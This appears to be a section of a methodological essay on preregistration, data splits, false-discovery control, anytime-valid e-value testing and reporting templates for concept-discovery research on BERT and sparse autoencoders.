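A multiverse analysis shows how much a result depends on the analyst's choices, but the analyst can still choose which analyses to include after seeing some of the results. Preregistration addresses this with a dated record of the hypotheses and analysis plan, usually on a website such as the Open Science Framework. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) argued for it in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced much of the work on BERT. They searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, and found only four papers that mentioned preregistration, two of which shared a plan of their own.

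### What a plan fixes and what it leaves free

Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that researchers running an experiment write down their hypotheses, what they will measure and how, which data they will use, their parameter settings, and the analysis they will use to decide the question. Researchers may depart from the plan later if they report what they changed and why.

Only confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis, needs a preregistered plan. Most concept discovery is exploratory, meaning that it looks for patterns that could become hypotheses. For example, an analyst who clusters activations to see what groups form doesn't yet have a prediction to preregister.

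A preregistered plan stops the data from influencing the analysis choices. In Gelman and Loken's notation, it replaces T(y; φ(y)) with T(y; φ). The result still depends on the choices, φ. Even if both BERT teams had registered every setting in advance, they would still have reported very different match rates for parts of speech. Preregistration therefore makes it harder for an analyst to keep trying settings until the clusters look right, but the registered settings can still be arbitrary. Registering a small set of specifications, as Linde and colleagues recommend, helps with both problems.

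Plans, even specific ones, also leave gaps. For example, "We will count the clusters in layer 12 that match a part of speech at a 90% threshold" doesn't specify what the 90% is a share of, whether to count tokens or distinct words, or what to do with two-word clusters. Code that computes the final number from the raw text leaves fewer gaps than a description. Mahale's preregistered circuit study did part of this by fixing in advance the program that turned each circuit into a claim.

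A registered report is a stricter form of preregistration. Reviewers assess the plan before the study begins, and the journal promises to publish the result whatever it is. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, cite a comparison of psychology articles in which the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of ordinary articles and 44% of registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, which would explain part of the gap, but the gap is large enough to suggest that ordinary publication filters out many negative results. In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no NLP journal that offered registered reports.

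### Discovery on one part of the data, confirmation on another

An analyst can run a confirmatory test of an exploratory finding on text that played no part in the discovery. She splits the text beforehand and explores one part freely, changing the number of clusters, reading their members or dropping an uninteresting layer. Then she freezes the model version, the layer, the dictionary or cluster centres, the labels and the match threshold. She writes down a prediction and the result that would count against it, and runs the test once on the remaining text.

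The analyst described at the start went from 400 to 1,000 clusters and found that footballers now had their own cluster. She could predict that at least 80% of the new tokens that fall into this cluster will be names of footballers. If annotators find that only 150 of 200 such tokens are, or 75%, the prediction has failed. She can still report the 75%, but if she lowers the threshold to 70% and calls the result a confirmation, the split has achieved nothing. She would need more text to test the lower threshold.

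An SAE is easy to freeze because its encoder can process any new activation. Ward clustering has no rule for new points, so the analyst has to add one, such as assigning each token to the cluster with the nearest centre. She could also cluster the new text from scratch and look for a footballer cluster again, but that would test the clustering procedure rather than her original label.

New text is only one option, and each option supports a different claim:

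| What is new | What stays the same | What a successful prediction supports |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Network, dictionary or clusters, labels | The label fits inputs that played no part in writing it |
| Seed | Network, text, settings | The concept doesn't depend on one training run |
| Network | Text, procedure, matching rule | Another network has learned a similar concept |

Each network has its own activation space, so the analyst can't match latents in a new network simply by comparing directions. She has to use another method, such as correlating their activity on the same text.

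Guo and colleagues used a split of this kind, with 7,063 prompts for choosing latents and 1,755 others for measuring the effects of interventions.

The text used to give latents their concepts and the text used to test those concepts should also come from different documents. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) divided WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into continuous blocks, with 60% used to train SAEs, 20% to give each latent a concept and 20% to test those concepts. Of the 600 selected latents, 191 had a concept that was too rare in the test part, and 118 of these shared the same one, the fragment "send" in "Townsend". It occurred 140 times in the labelling part, all in one article, and never in the test part. A random split by sentence would probably have put that article in both parts, and the test could then have "confirmed" many of these latents from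 a single article.

### What happened to one frozen plan

The same study shows how a plan can change once results arrive. For each latent, the researchers looked for the next token that was most over-represented when the latent was active, and treated that token as the latent's concept. They selected the 150 latents with the strongest over-representation in each of four SAEs, removed each latent's contribution from the model's activations, and calculated

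$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\text{SE}}.$$

Here ΔL_C is the rise in the model's prediction loss where the next token is the concept, ΔL_¬C is the rise elsewhere, and SE is the standard error of the difference. A latent passed if S exceeded 1.96 and the loss on its concept rose. The researchers ran the same test on control latents that were about as active but had a different concept.

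They committed a plan on 1 September 2026, before the first run with controls. In it, they fixed the main outcome (the gap between the two pass rates) and the rules for choosing latents and controls, and said they would withdraw the claim if the confidence interval for the gap included zero. An entry in a public registry would be stronger evidence than a committed file, because the owner of a code repository can alter commit dates.

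In the first run, 46% of the selected latents and 7% of the controls passed. After seeing this result, the researchers made seven changes, including introducing the three-way split and redefining a latent's concept as the next token instead of the current one. In the revised analysis, 45% of the selected latents and 0.5% of the controls passed, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from 29 to 58 percentage points.

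Strictly speaking, only the first run tested the plan, and even that run used a slightly different pass criterion. But the paper lists the changes, so readers can see that the gap was large both times. The 45% is less certain, since it falls to 31% if latents with concepts too rare to test count as failures. Another intervention, which switches a latent on where it is normally inactive, supported 65% of latents. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports this figure separately because the test wasn't in the plan and had no matched controls.

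A latent can also fail because the test is too weak. To check this, the researchers removed directions that, judging by the model's gradients, should affect the concept. The test detected 90% of these directions in Pythia-160M, but only 7% in one layer of Pythia-410M. A plan should therefore include a positive control of this kind, or a failed prediction will be hard to interpret.

### Testing many latents

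An SAE offers thousands of latents to test, so some will pass a test by chance. The usual ways to validate latents include reading their top-activating examples, scoring their descriptions, intervening on them, and correlating their activity with labels. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) argues that none of the usual ways controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings.

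The paper turns to knockoffs, a method from general statistics. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent's activity that relates to the other latents as the original does but has no link of its own to the label. Let W_j be the amount by which latent j predicts the label better than its copy. A useless latent is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the copies that win by a margin t show roughly how many useless latents win by that margin:

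$$\widehat{\text{FDR}}(t) = \frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}}$$

If 40 latents score at least t higher than their copies and 3 copies score at least t higher than their latents, the estimate is (3 + 1)/40, or 10%. This estimate concerns only prediction. Guo and colleagues point out that controlling selection errors does not test the effect of an intervention.

### Testing while results arrive

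Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, so an analyst may want to train one at a time and stop when the answer is clear. With ordinary p-values, stopping this way raises the false positive rate. Patra and Jha simulated studies with no real effect in which the researcher checks the data up to 100 times and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. This gave a false positive in 37.6% of the studies, compared with 2.2% for a procedure based on e-values.

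An e-value is a number that can't be negative and whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. As *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains, a researcher can multiply e-values as the data arrive:

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} E_i, \qquad P(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha$$

M behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, where the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore stop as soon as M reaches 20 while keeping the error rate at or below 5%. For simple hypotheses, the likelihood ratio of each new observation is a suitable e-value, according to *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026).

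These methods come from general statistics, but they would suit repeated SAE runs. Suppose an analyst suspects that a latent recurs in 90% of runs and wants to reject the hypothesis that it recurs in at most half. After each run, she multiplies M by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if the latent recurs and by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if it doesn't. If the true rate is 50%, these factors average 1.

Six recurrences in a row bring M to 34, so she can stop. If the latent fails to recur once early on, she needs eight recurrences in nine runs. If she had committed to exactly five runs, five recurrences would have been enough (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03), so the freedom to stop at any time requires one extra run. The 5% guarantee covers only the decision to stop. It no longer holds if she lowers the match threshold after the third run because the latent narrowly missed it.

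### Can anyone script exploration?

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents objections to preregistration as a dialogue between a supporter and a sceptic. The sceptic cites a study of multilingual BERT which found that knowledge transfers best between languages with similar structures, and asks how anyone could have known beforehand which differences between languages would matter. The supporter replies that exploratory work needn't be preregistered. The sceptic then argues that if registered studies gain prestige, supervisors will push students towards confirmatory work, which the supporter says would be welcome.

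The sceptic's worry is stronger in concept discovery, where unsupervised methods are meant to find concepts that nobody has listed. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is what SAEs are good for. Simpler methods do better when researchers specify a concept in advance and want to detect it or steer a model towards it. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, replacing a model's activations with SAE latents did not improve predictive power.

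SAEs have done better at generating hypotheses. In one project, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, chose the latents that best predicted how much readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model describe them. One concept learned from the headlines was "protests or actions of dissent". Peng and colleagues argue that unreliable latents do less harm here because researchers can check each hypothesis afterwards.

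This is convincing if the check uses headlines that played no part in choosing the latent. Annotators can then mark which new headlines are about protest, and the researchers can compare engagement without using the SAE. For a claim about the network, the latent would also need to recur with other seeds. So although Peng and colleagues defend exploration, their position makes confirmation more important.

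### Running first and registering later

Søgaard and colleagues imagine Hippocrates studying soldiers with brain injuries. He has one hypothesis about the heart and one about the brain. After examining the soldiers, he registers only the hypothesis that fits what he saw. An analyst with a public model and a public corpus could do the same in an afternoon. Clinical trials have an obvious deadline for registration, just before the first patient joins a treatment group, but NLP has no equivalent. Van Miltenburg and colleagues accept that registration can't stop someone determined to cheat.

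The supporter in the dialogue suggests registering before collecting the data. The sceptic answers that this would allow only one registered study per dataset, and few NLP papers introduce new data. In concept discovery, however, new material is fairly easy to get. A plan can specify text that doesn't exist yet, such as next month's news. It can also take its random seeds from a future public lottery draw, so that the analyst can't try them privately first. Someone could still register ten plans and publish the results of only one, unless all the plans are public.

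A plan that is too strict can also backfire. Søgaard and colleagues compare two researchers who both expect the same method to win. One finds that a rival method does better and publishes that result, vaguely presenting it as what she had expected. The other keeps trying datasets until his favourite wins. In their paper, a sceptic of preregistration thinks the first researcher's flexibility does less damage, and a supporter replies that preregistration can accommodate her work by reclassifying it as exploratory. The supporter's reply seems right. If an analyst predicts that grammatical information will peak in the upper layers but finds that it peaks in the middle ones, she should be able to report that openly. Otherwise she will be tempted to search for a corpus that fits her prediction.

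There is little direct evidence on how well preregistration works in this field. Workshops at two machine-learning conferences, ICCV 2019 and NeurIPS 2021, tried to encourage it, but Søgaard and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the workshops had seemingly not changed practice yet.

### Proposals for reporting and auditing

Reporting rules are less demanding than preregistration and also apply to exploratory work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state which behaviour and inputs they want to explain, what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. It then asks them to report how much the best explanation leaves unexplained, whether other explanations fit equally well, how the result varies with seeds and analysis choices, and how it compares with a baseline such as a random network. The paper's formal notation is optional, and its framework excludes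 purely exploratory work. The paper acknowledges that researchers could still define the task so that the explanation they prefer does best, but readers would be able to see how they had defined it.

More narrowly, Korznikov and colleagues propose their three frozen baselines as a minimal sanity check for new SAEs. Each baseline requires a full training run, which took about 12 hours on one high-end graphics card in their experiments. That is manageable for a single SAE, but the time adds up quickly across a multiverse analysis.

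In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for reviewing to continue after publication. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but hard to compare because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform for replications, negative results and comments on individual experiments, from which the community would develop guidelines. Their suggestions for SAEs include checking how many instances of a concept a latent misses and intervening to test whether absorption is the cause.

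The platform would also record which results each claim relies on and warn followers when one of those results fails. For instance, it could have warned anyone relying on matches between the Gemma Scope SAEs once their shared seed became known. But the platform doesn't have a community of users yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it can't work without one.

Any of these rules can become a formality. The sceptic in the dialogue expects short forms to grow as institutions add requirements, and Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. For example, an analyst can truthfully say that she used a random baseline when she only shuffled the tags, which makes the baseline far too easy to beat. A better form would require her to report what the baseline removed and its score.

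### A one-page reporting template

The middle column of this template lists items from published proposals. The right-hand column adds details that could have explained or prevented disagreements between the studies in earlier sections. Van Miltenburg and colleagues wrote their questions about judges for analyzing system errors, but the questions apply equally well to cluster labels.

| Choice | Published proposals ask for | Worth adding |
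|---|---|---|
| Input text | Which data, why, and how the researchers split them (van Miltenburg and colleagues) | Word-frequency limits, dropped tokens, documents that appear in both parts |
| Layer and preprocessing | Parameter settings (van Miltenburg and colleagues) | The exact vector, any rescaling or removed dimensions, results for every layer examined |
| Distance and algorithm | Sensitivity to analysis choices (*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*) | The result with at least one other defensible option |
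| Granularity | Parameter settings (van Miltenburg and colleagues) | Cluster sizes or number of latents in use, and results at a much coarser and a much finer setting |
| Seed | Variation across seeds (*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*) | Number of runs, matching rule, any shared starting weights or data order |
| Labels | Number, training and reliability of judges (van Miltenburg and colleagues) | Instructions to judges, results for random groups, near misses in tests of descriptions |
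| Match threshold | Cut-offs set in advance (van Miltenburg and colleagues) | What the percentage is a share of, tokens or distinct words, minimum cluster size, results at nearby thresholds |
| Summary statistic | Main outcome and how to measure it (van Miltenburg and colleagues) | Raw counts beside averages and normalised curves |
| Baseline | Null baselines (Lan and colleagues); frozen SAEs (Korznikov and colleagues) | What each baseline removes, and its score at the same settings |
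| Intervention | A causal test, such as ablation (Lan and colleagues) | A positive control |
| Status of the claim | Exploratory or confirmatory, and changes to the plan (van Miltenburg and colleagues); scope and remaining alternatives (*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*) | Number of settings tried before the final one, and the result that would have made the researchers withdraw the claim |

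Researchers doing exploratory work can leave out the withdrawal condition, but the number of settings they tried is then especially useful.
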